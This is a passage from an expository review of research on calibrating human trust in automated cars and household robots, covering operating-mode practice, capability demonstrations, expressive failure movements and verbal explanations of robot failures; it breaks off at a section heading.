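The researchers conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in how far people's trust was from the system's measured performance, and the introduction for about 3% more. Part of that difference comes from how the distance was measured. The system performed better in some sets than in others, so even people who gave every set the same rating would have been closer to the measured performance with some sets. The two effects were much closer in size for the trust ratings themselves, where the set of cases accounted for about 6% of the variation and the introduction added about 5%.

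Warnings about problems that don't exist also test the objection, because they lower trust without any benefit. In the cruise-control experiment, trust fell only at first, and Beggiato concludes that drivers are better off with more information in the long run. But those drivers had to use the cruise control for three full drives, so they had plenty of evidence that the extra warnings were wrong. The owner of a home robot doesn't have to send it for soup, so distrust caused by a false warning about spills could last as long as any other low expectation. A correct warning can have the same effect if a software update later fixes the spilling and nobody tells the owner.

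## Letting users try the operating modes before real use

The owner of a fetching robot can read in the manual that in safe stop the robot stays still until someone releases it, but may still be unprepared when it halts halfway across the kitchen with a cup of hot tea in its hand. They have to recognise that it has stopped for safety and isn't working out a route, take the cup from its grip, and find the release. A trial run with an empty cup would show them what the stop looks like, how firmly the robot grips the cup, and how long they take to deal with the stop.

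Time is especially hard to convey in words. *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars* (Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier simulator experiment in which drivers had seven seconds to take back control of a car that otherwise needed no watching. A car at 120 kilometres an hour covers about 233 metres in seven seconds, so that may be less time than it sounds. Participants went through three of these take-overs in twenty minutes. Afterwards they thought less of the car's safety advantages but trusted it more, so experiencing a machine's limits doesn't necessarily reduce trust.

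Most research on practising with operating modes comes from simulated driving. It distinguishes limitations, the known boundaries of a design, from malfunctions, which are unexpected errors within those boundaries. When a self-driving car reaches a limitation, such as the end of the motorway, it prompts the driver to take over, but a malfunction comes without that prompt. For the fetching robot, a staircase would be a limitation, and losing track of a cup on an ordinary table would be a malfunction.

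### Practising a malfunction before it happens

Two German simulator experiments tested how take-over requests, malfunctions and preparation affect trust. In both, the car drove itself along a motorway and overtook slower traffic while the driver played a game on a tablet. The researchers paused the drive after each overtaking manoeuvre and asked the driver to rate their trust from 1 to 7.

Before the main drive of the first experiment, all 31 participants practised with the automation and experienced one take-over request and one mild malfunction. In the malfunction, the car gave a warning, indicated right, slowed down and stopped at the roadside, a response the researchers called the safe mode. Nobody told the participants why the malfunction had happened. Although they had all practised a take-over request, average trust still dipped from 5.52 to 5.28 after the first one on the main drive,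 then returned to 5.52. Halfway through, the car malfunctioned for 16 participants and overtook normally for the other 15. A second take-over request near the end lowered trust in both groups. Trust had not recovered by the last rating, but that rating came after only one more spell of automated driving.

The second experiment, with 47 people in the analysis, left out the take-over requests and varied how drivers were prepared. Prepared drivers learned that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the car's sensors and trigger the safe mode. They also received a detailed explanation of the safe mode and experienced a malfunction and a safe stop during practice. Unprepared drivers heard only that the car would enter a safe mode if it malfunctioned. The car then malfunctioned on the main drive for about half of each group. The ratings below are from everyone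 who experienced a malfunction in either experiment.

| Preparation for the malfunction | People | Trust before it | Trust just after | Trust at the next rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice without explanation (first experiment) | 16 | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Neither (second experiment) | 11 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Practice and explanation (second experiment) | 12 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

In the second experiment, trust fell by 0.47 points among unprepared drivers and by 0.08 among prepared ones. The preparation had not clearly made drivers warier at the outset. Before the main drive, prepared drivers' trust averaged 5.19, which was not significantly different from the unprepared drivers' 5.33.

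The evidence that preparation prevented a drop in trust is weaker than it looks. The researchers tested each group's ratings separately, and a clear dip in one small group but not in another doesn't establish that the two groups differ. The rating just after the malfunction also used seven trust questions instead of the usual five and came with extra questionnaires. Ratings fell by 0.12 at the same point among prepared drivers whose car worked perfectly, so the longer questionnaire may have lowered scores a little by itself. By the end of the drive, the prepared and unprepared drivers who had experienced the malfunction gave almost the same ratings, 5.90 and 5.96, so at most the preparation prevented a brief dip.

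### Whether steady trust is accurate trust

The prepared drivers were arguably right not to change their minds. They expected a malfunction more than the unprepared drivers did (3.82 compared with 2.39 on a short set of questions), and the car behaved as the researchers had told them it would. Similarly, an owner who has practised safe stops with the fetching robot could recognise what has happened when it freezes and think no worse of it.

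But the ratings would look the same if the preparation had only reassured people. The researchers didn't ask drivers how often they thought the car would malfunction, or measure whether they watched the road more closely near white lorries. They also had no benchmark for how much trust the car deserved. In the first experiment, the car pulled over once in about 37 kilometres. Pulling over that often would be alarming on a real motorway, yet the drivers who had experienced it rated their trust at 5.99 by the end of the main stretch. They may have reasoned that the car had stopped safely, or felt that nothing in a simulator could hurt them.

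Researchers could test this by giving equally prepared drivers cars that malfunction at different rates. Drivers with accurate trust should come to trust the less reliable car less, while those the preparation had only reassured would trust both about equally. A harsher test would be a malfunction in which the car fails to reach the roadside. The preparation covered safe stops, so trust should fall.

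### Separating practice from explanation

The prepared drivers had both an explanation and a practice run, so the second experiment can't show which mattered. Körber, Baseler and Bengler's introductions had the same problem, because the drivers who read a warning also rehearsed an emergency.

In the first experiment, all participants had practised the malfunction and the safe stop without learning the cause, and their trust still fell by 0.63 points when the car malfunctioned on the main drive. Practice alone apparently didn't protect their trust, which suggests that much of the protection came from the explanation. The comparison is loose, because these drivers were different people, played a different game and had already experienced a take-over request.

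Another simulator study used a design that can separate the effects of reading about a take-over request and experiencing one. One group of drivers received no preparation, one read a description, one experienced a request, and one did both. Preparation improved performance more in the first take-over than in a later one, presumably because every driver had some practice by the later one. Trust rose in all four groups over the drive, but the unprepared drivers trusted the car most both before and after it. Preparation therefore seems to have lowered trust somewhat while helping drivers in their first take-over. These results compare prepared drivers with unprepared ones, so they don't show how much practice adds to a good description.

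### Manuals, quizzes and guided drives

Tutorials fall between reading and practice. *User Education in Automated Driving* (Forster, Hergeth and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching people to change modes in a simulated car. The car had an assisted mode, in which the driver had to keep watching the road, and a self-driving mode, in which the driver could look away until the car signalled that it needed help. All 24 participants, who worked for BMW, read a general description of both modes. Eight then read a four-page manual, and another eight took a computer quiz. The quiz showed the car's buttons and displays, asked how to make a particular mode change, and explained each wrong answer.

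An experimenter then rated how well each person changed modes on the road, from 1 (quick and without problems) to 5 (needed help). Forster and colleagues report these averages.

| Change of mode | Description only | Manual | Quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving to assisted | 3.38 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| Manual driving to self-driving | 3.50 | 1.88 | 3.00 |
| Assisted to self-driving | 2.87 | 2.63 | 1.38 |
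| Self-driving to assisted | 2.75 | 3.00 | 2.87 |

Neither method was better overall. The manual helped most with switching from manual driving to self-driving, and the quiz helped most with switching from assisted driving to self-driving. Neither helped with switching from self-driving back to assisted driving. With eight people in each group, part of this pattern could be chance, but the results suggest that people who learn one mode change don't necessarily learn another. Someone who has practised handing the fetching robot over to a remote operator may still hesitate when the operator hands it back.

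The quiz may also have caused some confusion between modes. One question taught that the car had to be well positioned in its lane before the self-driving mode would start. People who did the quiz were the most likely to know this, but they were also more likely to believe, wrongly, that it applied to the assisted mode, though that second difference wasn't statistically significant. If it is real, practice in one mode can reduce functional specificity unless the teaching also covers where the rule doesn't apply.

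Nobody in the study practised with the working system before the test. Forster and colleagues left out a version in which people could click around freely, because it would teach operation by trial and error without explaining the system. They cite earlier findings that people learn to operate driving automation much sooner than they form an accurate mental model of it. So an owner could become skilled with a robot's controls in an afternoon and still misjudge what the robot can carry.

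Later experiments also favour active learning, at least for taking over from the car. *Is text-based user manual enough?* (Chen, Guo and Ebnali, 2023) compared written, video and interactive guides to a simulated self-driving car. People with the written guide scored lower than both other groups on strategic knowledge, and lower than the video group on knowledge of procedures. The interactive guide improved how people took over. In a simulator study with 65 people, Feinauer found that adding game elements to the instruction improved motivation, mental models and reliance behaviour. Reliance behaviour is the most useful of these results for calibration, because it concerns what people did with the car.

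Researchers disagree about when to teach users. Forster and colleagues prefer to finish the teaching before the first drive, since people who switch on a self-driving mode want relief from driving and may not sit through explanations. *First encounters with the automated vehicle* argues instead that teaching during the first automated drive saves time and could engage people more, and it describes a tutorial for doing so. Teaching during first use could also suit household robots when the job is harmless. An owner can learn about remote operation while an operator fetches a book, but it is better to learn about spills before the robot carries a real pan of soup.

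### Whether better knowledge makes people act sooner

In the Dresden study, complete information about a car's limits did not make drivers take over faster. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety* (2020) reports the opposite for adaptive cruise control. All 78 drivers in the study had some experience with the technology. Half learned only how to switch it on and adjust it, while the other half were also told in detail what it could and couldn't do. On a test before the simulator drive, the better-informed group answered 93% of questions correctly, compared with 66% for the other group.

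The drivers then met three hazards that the cruise control did not respond to: a work zone, a slow motorcycle, and a vehicle ahead that was off-centre in its lane. Among drivers who switched the system off, the better-informed did so sooner in all three cases. The less-informed drivers came much closer to the hazards and had more collisions, though there were few overall. The better-informed drivers were more likely to switch the system off at all only for the motorcycle.

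The better-informed drivers may have reacted faster because they already knew that the cruise control could miss a motorcycle and were watching for it. When the system failed to respond, drivers had to notice for themselves. However, the researchers assigned people to groups by their answers to a screening questionnaire, not at random, so the better-informed drivers may have had more relevant experience to begin with.

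The better-informed drivers were also more likely to switch off the cruise control when it was handling the situation and had begun to slow down for a slow vehicle ahead. That may have been prudent, but a robot owner who takes over whenever a hazard appears would lose some of the help they paid for. The drivers' training consisted of information rather than practice, so the experiment shows that a good mental model is useful, but not that people need hands-on sessions to form one.

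### Trying the real thing with an expert present

In the main study by Walker and colleagues, employees of a Dutch ministry drove Tesla, Mercedes and Volvo cars on real roads. The cars could steer and keep their distance but needed constant supervision. Each participant drove for about 20 minutes and also rode as a passenger, with an expert in the front seat who explained the functions and prompted them to use the automation. The analysis covers 106 people, none of whom had been in such a car before. They rated how much they trusted the cars in 12 situations, from 1 to 5, before the drive, immediately after it and two weeks later. The ratings for seven situations changed after the drive.

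| Situation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping lane and distance in average traffic | 4.21 | 4.62 | 4.43 |
| The car ahead brakes hard | 3.49 | 4.04 | 3.87 |
| A curve on the motorway | 3.63 | 2.81 | 2.52 |
| Driving at night | 3.61 | 3.28 | 3.26 |
| Heavy rain | 2.96 | 2.57 | 2.71 |
| The lane ends | 2.93 | 2.23 | 2.24 |
| A deer crosses the road | 2.69 | 2.20 | 2.08 |

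The trust ratings moved in different directions, which a general rise or fall in trust could not have produced. This makes them better evidence of calibration than steady ratings would be. Before the drive, participants trusted the cars slightly more in a curve than behind a hard-braking vehicle. Afterwards, they trusted them much less in the curve. All the cars could brake for a vehicle ahead, but they sometimes left their lane in tight curves, and most participants saw this happen.

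Some of the other ratings are harder to judge. The researchers didn't measure how well the cars drove at night, so they can't show that lower trust in them at night was more accurate. The questionnaire also asked about this type of car in general, although the models differed. For instance, only the Mercedes could adapt to a new speed limit, so no single rating would have been right for all three makes.

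It is also unclear how much of the learning came from driving. No participant met a deer, yet trust in the cars' response to one fell by half a point. Walker and colleagues think that experience helped people reason about situations they hadn't met, but the experts may have told them that the cars couldn't detect animals. Participants also had an introductory presentation, and no group heard the explanations without driving, so the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these influences. *Trust in automated vehicles*, a later overview by Walker, Forster and colleagues, concludes that experience plays a vital role in calibration. The Dutch result fits that view, but it most directly supports the use of drives with a knowledgeable person in the next seat.

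### What studies with robots have tested

No 2025 or 2026 trial of a household, care or assistive robot appears to have tested advance practice directly. In a direct test, some users would practise the operating modes, others would get only a description, and researchers would compare both groups' beliefs with what the robot can do. Several studies partly match this design.

Researchers often train every participant before testing something else. *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence for Navigation* (2026) had participants practise steering a robot remotely, switching cameras and allowing for the robot's size. Each person practised until they had completed four of five exercises, which typically took about ten minutes. This is a sensible model for a home robot because practice ends when the user can do the job, not after a fixed time. But the study had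 no untrained group, so it can't show how much the practice helped.

*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes a way of trying out shared control by degrees. Participants first practised grasping three objects with a robot arm and a joystick. They then learned to use a dial that set α, the fraction of each movement command that came from the robot:

command = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command

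At α = 0.25, the arm mostly follows the joystick, and at α = 0.75 it mostly follows its own plan. A user who wants to reach past a can that the robot plans to grasp would feel the difference straight away, and could lower α. They couldn't judge from the formula alone how strongly the arm would resist.

Some participants in *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) found an assistive arm less frightening after hearing that it would not reach across the table. One said, "Once you know where the robot stops it is less intimidating/scary." In long-term care, *Engaging Older Adults and Staff in the Co-Design and Evaluation* found that older people's comfort and confidence with a robot and a virtual-reality system rose between their first and last sessions. Reducing fear is a benefit, but it improves calibration only if the person was more afraid than the robot warranted.

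The evidence from professional care is limited too. A review, *Enhancing trust in healthcare robotics*, found only three studies of health workers' trust that met its criteria. One reported higher trust after people interacted with a robot, but 20 people answered the questionnaire beforehand and only five afterwards. The 15 who dropped out may have been the least impressed. Carers do seem to want hands-on teaching. In *Social robot design preferences as reported by stakeholders*, informal carers, professional carers and healthcare providers all preferred in-person training and liked online videos least. These preferences help predict which training they would attend, but not which would teach them most.

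In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026) plan a more direct test. People who care for older adults will teach household tasks to a pair of robot arms in a real home setting. One group will first have an extra visit to watch expert videos and practise teaching the robot. Both groups will then teach it with automatic feedback over two visits. The researchers will measure trust and the gap between how well people think the robot performs and how well it actually performs. Most driving studies don't measure this gap. However, the extra visit combines instruction with practice, so the comparison will again test the two together. The study also concerns teaching a robot new skills, which is more demanding than using its existing modes.

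### A proposal to start at the robot's boundaries

Pagliarani and colleagues propose "capability onboarding", which would make such sessions a standard part of starting to use a robot. They argue that drivers of partly automated cars now discover the limits by watching the car fail during their first few trips. With onboarding, users would experience a robot's limits in structured first sessions and would need accurate expectations before using it unsupervised. At present, users form those expectations only through owning the robot, if at all. Nobody has yet tested the proposal in a trial.

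In a first session with the fetching robot, the owner might send it for an empty cup and trigger a safe stop on the way. They might then ask for a plastic wine glass, watch the robot request an operator, approve the operator session, see which signals show that someone is connected, and end the session. Finally, they could use shared control to choose a grip themselves. Each step is harmless and shows the owner something they will later have to recognise or do. Researchers have developed algorithms for choosing the most informative situations.

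Onboarding can also correct undertrust. Pagliarani and colleagues give the example of a robot that hands cups of water to hospital patients. Staff would offer demonstrations to patients who overestimate the risk. A patient who expects a painful grip could feel how gently the arm yields before accepting a drink from it.

The proposal includes measures for a trial. Researchers would measure how far people overestimate or underestimate the robot's sensing range, tolerance of contact and success rate. In the same sessions, they would count how often people intervened, avoided the robot unnecessarily or drew back from it.

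Those measures would catch a mistake that a practical test would miss. The owner might complete every exercise, promptly stopping the robot and handing control to the operator, yet still wrongly believe that the robot succeeds 85% of the time with both cups and glasses. A staged failure shows what the robot does when something goes wrong and what the owner should do next, but not how often the robot will drop a glass in ordinary use.

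## Demonstrating what the robot's body can and cannot do

An owner who has practised a safe stop may still not know whether the fetching robot can reach the back of a shelf or lift a full casserole. Few owners would sit through a demonstration of the robot touching every spot in the kitchen, so a short demonstration has to rely on a handful of movements. The most useful movements depend on what the owner already believes. *Show Me What You Can Do* (Gao, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to calculate which ones to show.

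### Planning around the observer's beliefs

The method concerns a robot's reachable workspace, the set of points its hand can reach. For each point *x* around the robot, the true reach *f*(*x*) is 1 if the hand can reach *x* and 0 if it can't. The observer's belief *b*(*x*) is the probability they assign to the hand being able to reach *x*. The aim is to find the set of demonstrations that is smallest by some measure, such as length, and still brings the total gap between *b* and *f* over all points below a chosen limit.

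To do this, the planner has to predict what people will conclude from each movement. Gao and colleagues assume that people watch the robot's hand and generalise to nearby points:

new *b*(*x*) ∝ old *b*(*x*) × *e*<sup>−γ*d*</sup>

Here *d* is the squared distance from *x* to the nearest point on the hand's path. The last factor is 1 on the path and shrinks with distance, so points near the path become more believable than points far from it. With a large γ, the observer draws conclusions only about points very close to the path.

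The planner then looks for the cheapest next movement. Each point *x* that the hand passes through adds this cost:

α*e*<sup>β(*b*(*x*) − *f*(*x*))</sup>

The constants α and β control how strongly the observer's beliefs influence the path. If the robot can reach a point but the observer doubts it, *b* − *f* is negative and the point has a low penalty, which draws the path towards it. If the robot can't reach a point but the observer believes it can, *b* − *f* is positive and the point has a high penalty, which pushes the path away. A second penalty favours smooth movements, and the hand must finish at a set target without hitting anything.

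The hand can't visit a point where *f* is 0, so *f* is 1 along any path the robot can follow. The push away from overestimated points therefore matters less than it seems to. In effect, minimizing the cost moves the hand to the reachable points that the observer doubts most.

### A counter with nine squares

Suppose a kitchen counter has three rows of three squares. The fetching robot can reach the front and centre rows but not the back row. Its owner doesn't know which squares it can reach, so *b* is 0.5 for every square, and the total gap is 9 × 0.5 = 4.5.

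This example assumes that the factor *p* = *e*<sup>−γ*d*</sup> halves with each unit of squared distance, so it is 1 on the path, 1/2 one square away, 1/4 one square away diagonally and 1/16 two squares away. The published formula gives beliefs only up to a constant factor, so the example also assumes that the owner would see such a path with probability 1 − *p* if the square were out of reach. By Bayes' rule, a prior belief *b* that the square is within reach then becomes *bp* / (*bp* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)).

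The robot first moves its hand up the left column, from the front row to the centre row. Its second movement must go from the front middle square to the centre right square, through either the front right square, where the owner's belief is now 0.06, or the centre middle square, where it is 0.50. With α and β both set to 1, the first route has a cost of 1.39 and the second about 1.60, so the robot goes through the front right. The owner's beliefs after the first and second movements are as follows:

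| Row | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back (out of reach) | 0.50, then 0.03 | 0.25, then 0.10 | 0.03, then 0.03 |
| Centre | 1.00, then 1.00 | 0.50, then 0.50 | 0.06, then 1.00 |
| Front | 1.00, then 1.00 | 0.50, then 1.00 | 0.06, then 1.00 |

The total gap falls from 4.5 to 3.66 after the first movement and to 0.66 after the second. The other route would have left a gap of 1.47, because the owner would still have doubted the front right square.

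The owner's belief about the centre middle square looks unrealistic. It stays at 0.50 although the owner has seen the hand reach the squares on three sides of it, and most people would infer that the hand can reach that square too. In a workshop version of the paper, Gao and colleagues explain that they treat points as independent during planning to keep the calculation manageable, but that their simulated observers do link neighbouring points.

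The back left square is a bigger problem for a home demonstration. The belief that the robot can reach it drops from 0.50 to 0.03 only because the second movement stays away from it. An owner could reasonably conclude that the square is out of reach if they knew the robot was showing its full range. Otherwise, they might assume it had no reason to go there. Saying "I'll show you everywhere I can reach" would help, but the model includes only movement.

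### Four demonstrations and a table to clear

Gao and colleagues tested the method online with 202 people. Each participant saw three simulated robots in random order. Two were simple arms with two links of different proportions, and the third was the right arm of PR2, a two-armed research robot. For each robot, participants watched four short videos of the arm moving, then marked which points on a grid they thought its hand could reach.

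The robot chose its movements in one of three ways. With the updated-belief method, it planned each movement around what the observer should have learned from the previous ones. With the fixed-belief method, it used the same planner but planned as if the observer learned nothing, so the arm mostly took efficient routes to its targets. With the traversal method, it moved its hand to unvisited points within reach, one after another.

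The accuracy score was the number of points participants marked correctly, divided by the total number of points that they marked, the robot could reach, or both. Someone who marked eight points, six of them correctly, for a robot that could reach ten would score 6/12, or 0.5. On average, the updated-belief method produced scores 65% higher than the fixed-belief method and 32% higher than traversal. All differences between methods were significant. However, the score penalises overestimates and underestimates alike, so these results don't show whether people's remaining errors were the dangerous kind.

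Participants then took turns with the same robot to clear four objects from a table, with the participant going first. The robot could reach only two of the objects. The team earned the full reward of 2 if the participant took the two objects the robot couldn't reach, and 0 otherwise. Teams earned significantly more with the updated-belief method than with the fixed-belief method, but not significantly more than with traversal.

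Accuracy and reward were only modestly related (correlation 0.203), perhaps partly because the task depended on just four positions. A participant could be wrong about many other positions and still divide the work perfectly, just as the owner in the earlier calculation could underestimate how well the robot handles cups and still make the right choice.

### Feeling sure about the robot's reach

Participants also rated each robot on a seven-point scale. Their agreement with the statement "It is easy to tell where the robot's hand can reach" had a correlation of only 0.109 with how accurately they had marked the grid, so it explained about 1% of the variation in accuracy. Their ratings of how far they could rely on the robot were almost uncorrelated (0.019) with how well they relied on it when clearing the table.

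Each of these ratings came from a single question, which makes them noisy, so the true relationships may be somewhat stronger. But the averages for the three methods also suggest that people misjudged how much they had learned. People who saw the traversal videos judged the robots' reach more accurately than people who saw the fixed-belief videos, yet they tended to find it harder to tell where the robots could reach. They also rated the robots as less predictable, so the odd-looking movements may have put them off. If a company chose between these two demonstrations by asking customers how well they understood the robot, it would probably pick the fixed-belief videos, even though customers would learn less from them.

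The updated-belief method did best on both counts, so a demonstration doesn't have to sacrifice one for the other. It still makes sense for a demonstration mode to end with a short test. The robot could ask its owner to point to the squares it can reach, then repeat the movements for any the owner got wrong.

More accurate beliefs did not clearly raise trust, since people's reported trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the three methods. That would be a good result if the demonstrations corrected overestimates as well as underestimates, but a single question about trust may also have been too crude to detect a change.

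### From a flat simulation to a kitchen

The experiment had no group that marked the grid without watching a demonstration, so it can rank the three ways of choosing movements but can't show how much any of them improved on a first guess. The fixed-belief videos may even have misled viewers, if they took a few narrow paths to be everything the arm could do.

The planner also gives every point the same initial belief, as if the observer knew nothing. This is unrealistic for a home robot, because Dennler and colleagues found that people form expectations about robots' abilities from pictures alone. If most owners overestimate a humanoid's reach to the side and underestimate its reach upwards, a planner that starts from those beliefs would choose different movements. Makers could measure these beliefs by giving newcomers the grid before the demonstration.

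Gao and colleagues tested the method only on a flat plane and intend to extend it to three dimensions. A kitchen has shelves at several heights, with cupboard frames and crockery in the way. The robot may also be able to touch a mug at the back of a shelf but not turn its hand far enough to grip the handle. *Visible-Reachable Workspace for Perception-Aware Humanoid Design* (2026) adds that a robot may not be able to see a target when its arm is in position to reach it, so a map based on geometry alone can overstate the robot's usable workspace. Owners care whether the robot can bring them the mug, and to show that, *f*(*x*) would have to be 1 only where the robot can reach, see and grip it.

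Reach is also unusually easy to demonstrate. If the hand touches a point once, it will be able to reach that point tomorrow. But an owner who sees the robot carry one wine glass safely learns little about whether it would succeed 60% or 95% of the time.

### An attempt that explains its own failure

People can learn what Gao and colleagues' robots can't reach only by noticing where they never go. A robot can show a limit more directly by trying something beyond it, but an ordinary failure can be hard to interpret. If the fetching robot grips a heavy casserole and stops, its owner may not know whether it was trying to lift, push or turn the dish, or whether its software has crashed.

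*Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) presents a method for generating failed attempts that show both what the robot is trying to do and why it can't. The robot carries out the task until its hand can go no further. The hand then stays in place while the elbow, shoulder and base imitate the movement the hand would have made. When a cup is too heavy to lift, the robot keeps hold of it and raises its elbow, as a straining person might.

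The movement comes from an optimisation. The planner looks for the smoothest collision-free movement that keeps the hand fixed and scores well on imitation. Each of the other body parts contributes

(distance the part moves) × (distance the hand should have moved) × (cos θ)<sup>*k*</sup>

where θ is the angle between the two directions. Large movements score well because they are easy to notice, and the exponent *k* sets how much the direction matters. For example, an elbow could rise 10 centimetres straight up or move 15 centimetres at 45 degrees to the vertical. Leaving out the hand's distance, which is the same for both, the scores with *k* = 1 are 10 and 10.6, so the slanted movement wins. With *k* = 3, the value used in the user studies, they are 10 and 5.3, and the elbow goes straight up.

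Two simpler ways of imitating success looked wrong. When the planner copied the joint angles of a successful lift, the elbow went down, because that is where it ends up once an arm has lifted a cup. When it copied the path that each body part takes in a successful push, the robot swung to the left. Only the third approach, making the rest of the body do what the hand can't, worked for both lifting and pushing. It also produced readable attempts at opening a locked cabinet, turning a locked door handle and pushing a shelf sideways.

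Two preliminary studies with 60 people each determined the speed and number of repetitions. Participants found the attempt clearest when the robot strained quickly, relaxed at a moderate speed, and did this three times instead of once.

In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated PR2 failing at one of the five tasks. Half saw the expressive attempts, and the rest saw the robot back away from the point of failure and return to it three times, which was the best existing way to generate such movements automatically. Both versions used the same speeds and number of repetitions. Participants then ranked four possible goals and five possible causes from best to worst description.

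| Measure | Repeated failure | Expressive attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank of the correct goal | 1.65 | 1.05 |
| Share who ranked the correct goal first | 60% | 95% |
| Average rank of the correct cause | 3.02 | 1.98 |

The expressive attempts helped most with the two pushing tasks. A hand around a cup already suggests lifting, but a hand resting against a shelf could be doing many things. People had more trouble identifying why the robot couldn't do a task than what it was trying to do, partly because one of the other options, that the robot wasn't strong enough, was also a reasonable interpretation, and the method isn't meant to distinguish the two. The difference can matter to an owner, who needs the key if a cabinet is locked but can open it themselves if the robot is too weak.

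At the end, participants saw and compared both kinds of failure. They rated the expressive robot as more trustworthy and a better teammate, and were more willing to work with it in future, although both robots had failed at the same task for the same reason. The extra trust may be reasonable, since it is easier to help a robot whose problem is obvious. But the researchers didn't ask what else participants thought the robot could lift or push, so the study can't show whether the attempts made people's beliefs about its strength more accurate.

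### Where movement needs words

The method covers only tasks the robot fails because its hand can't move where it should. Kwon and colleagues note that it can't express failures of grasping or perception. For example, a robot that can't detect a wine glass can't show its owner the problem by imitating a movement.

Even a limit as simple as reach can be hard to convey by movement. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*, Han and Yanco (2020) analysed answers from 353 people who watched videos of the two-armed robot Baxter being asked for a cup. Viewers didn't know that the cup was slightly out of reach. Baxter did nothing, looked at the cup, or looked at it and repeatedly moved its arm towards it. In half of the versions, it also shook its head. Viewers wanted an explanation in every version. They took the headshake for disobedience and found the purpose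 of the arm movements unclear. *The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations* (Han, Phillips and Yanco, 2021), the full account of the experiment, reports that a repeat 15 months later supported all the major conclusions.

Baxter's repeated reaching resembles the repeated failures that Kwon and colleagues improved on, so people's confusion about it doesn't show that expressive attempts would confuse them too. However, an arm at full stretch can hardly move its elbow while its hand stays still, so the robot has few expressive motions available.

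The viewers' reasons for wanting an explanation also suggest what a demonstration of limits should contain. Of the 372 viewers, about 26% said the failure had not met their expectations, and 22% wanted to know whether the robot would do the task, would do it correctly or was capable of it. Another 12% wanted to fix the problem or get help with it, and about 6% wanted to correct something they had done. An explanation such as "The cup is ten centimetres too far away" lets an owner fix the problem by moving the cup.

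*Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task* (Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld, 2024) tested several ways for a real robot to explain a failure. Twenty-four people watched Fetch, a one-armed robot on wheels, move two blocks onto a tray and then fail with a third. In some cases the block was too far away or too wide for the gripper. In others it slipped from the robot's grip, or the robot reached for a block that wasn't there. Fetch then looked at the spot and did nothing more, made an arm gesture, projected an image onto the table, or spoke.

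Participants rated speech as closer to how a person would explain the same failure, by more than two points on a seven-point scale. They also said they wanted robots to announce failures out loud. Projected images did no better than gestures. The imaginary block surprised people more than the blocks that were too far away or too wide. This suggests that owners most need warning about the limits of a robot's perception, where movement helps least.

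These preferences don't show which explanation teaches people the most. When a block was too far away, the projector drew a red arc on the table at the arm's maximum reach, and when a block was too wide, it drew two lines showing how far the gripper could open. From these, viewers could work out what would happen with any other block. The spoken explanation, that the block was too large for the robot to pick up, applied only to that block. Ngo and colleagues asked about surprise and similarity to humans, but not which blocks the robot could pick up next. That question matters because Gao and colleagues found that people didn't always learn more from the demonstration they liked better. A robot could also combine the two explanations by drawing the arc and saying what it means.

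### Grasping limits and strength

In *Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020), a Fetch robot demonstrated a grasping limit to the people working with it. The robot and each participant took turns collecting items on a shopping list that only the participant could see. The robot couldn't pick up small sweets, and the participant couldn't pick up a corrosive cleaning agent. The robot could use a turn to show its limit by hovering its hand over the sweets.

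Its planner decided when this was worth a turn. It kept an estimate of what the participant believed about the robot's success rate with each item. At each step, it received a bonus equal to the overlap between the believed and true probabilities of success and failure. If the robot succeeds 80% of the time and the participant believes it succeeds 50% of the time, the overlap is 0.5 for success plus 0.2 for failure, or 0.7. A perfect match would score 1.

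Over five rounds, participants' beliefs about the robot became more accurate. Teams whose robot used the new planner earned more in the last three rounds than teams whose robot used a standard one, and participants trusted the robot with the new planner more at the end. But the design can't isolate the effect of hovering, because the new planner, unlike the standard one, also learned what the participant could and couldn't pick up.

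The analysis also left out four of the 28 participants. After the last round, these four had said that the robot was worse than themselves at picking up the cleaning agent, which they couldn't pick up at all. They may have misread the question, or they may not have learned what the robot could do. In the second case, leaving them out would make the calibration look better than it was.

Strength is harder to judge by eye than reach, and people may revise their opinion of it quickly. In *Leveraging Passive Compliance of Soft Robotics for Physical Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), ratings of a robot's strength rose from 3.84 to 4.74 out of 5 after people had carried a load with it, close to the 4.89 that people in an earlier study gave human partners. The ratings don't measure whether participants knew how much the robot could carry. Moving one load shows only that the robot can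 carry that much, and someone who has just seen it succeed could easily overestimate how much more it can carry.

A demonstration of strength could include a failure. A robot that fetches things might lift an empty casserole, then a half-full one, and then strain at a full one, as Kwon and colleagues describe, without lifting it off the counter. Its owner would learn that the robot's limit lies between a half-full casserole and a full one, and would see what the robot looks like when it reaches that limit.

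## Demonstrating how the robot acts in situations that matter most

A robot that fetches things may be able to lift a full casserole but lack the judgement to put it down safely, leaving it half over the edge of the counter. An owner could discover this by watching the robot work, but Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) point out in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* that this may take a while, because in most situations the outcome is much the same whatever the robot does next. A self-driving car on an empty highway can speed up slightly or steer slightly to one side without consequence. But if a car in front brakes hard, it has to slow down at once. Huang and colleagues call this a critical state because the choice of action strongly affects the outcome.

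Suppose one in every hundred moments of the fetching robot's kitchen work is critical. An owner who saw it at ten random moments would have less than a 10% chance of seeing a critical one (1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>). At the other moments, robots with good and bad judgement would look alike. Performance totals don't solve the problem either, because a passenger who hears that a car has driven a million miles without an accident still doesn't know which situations it can't handle.

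### Two tests for a critical state

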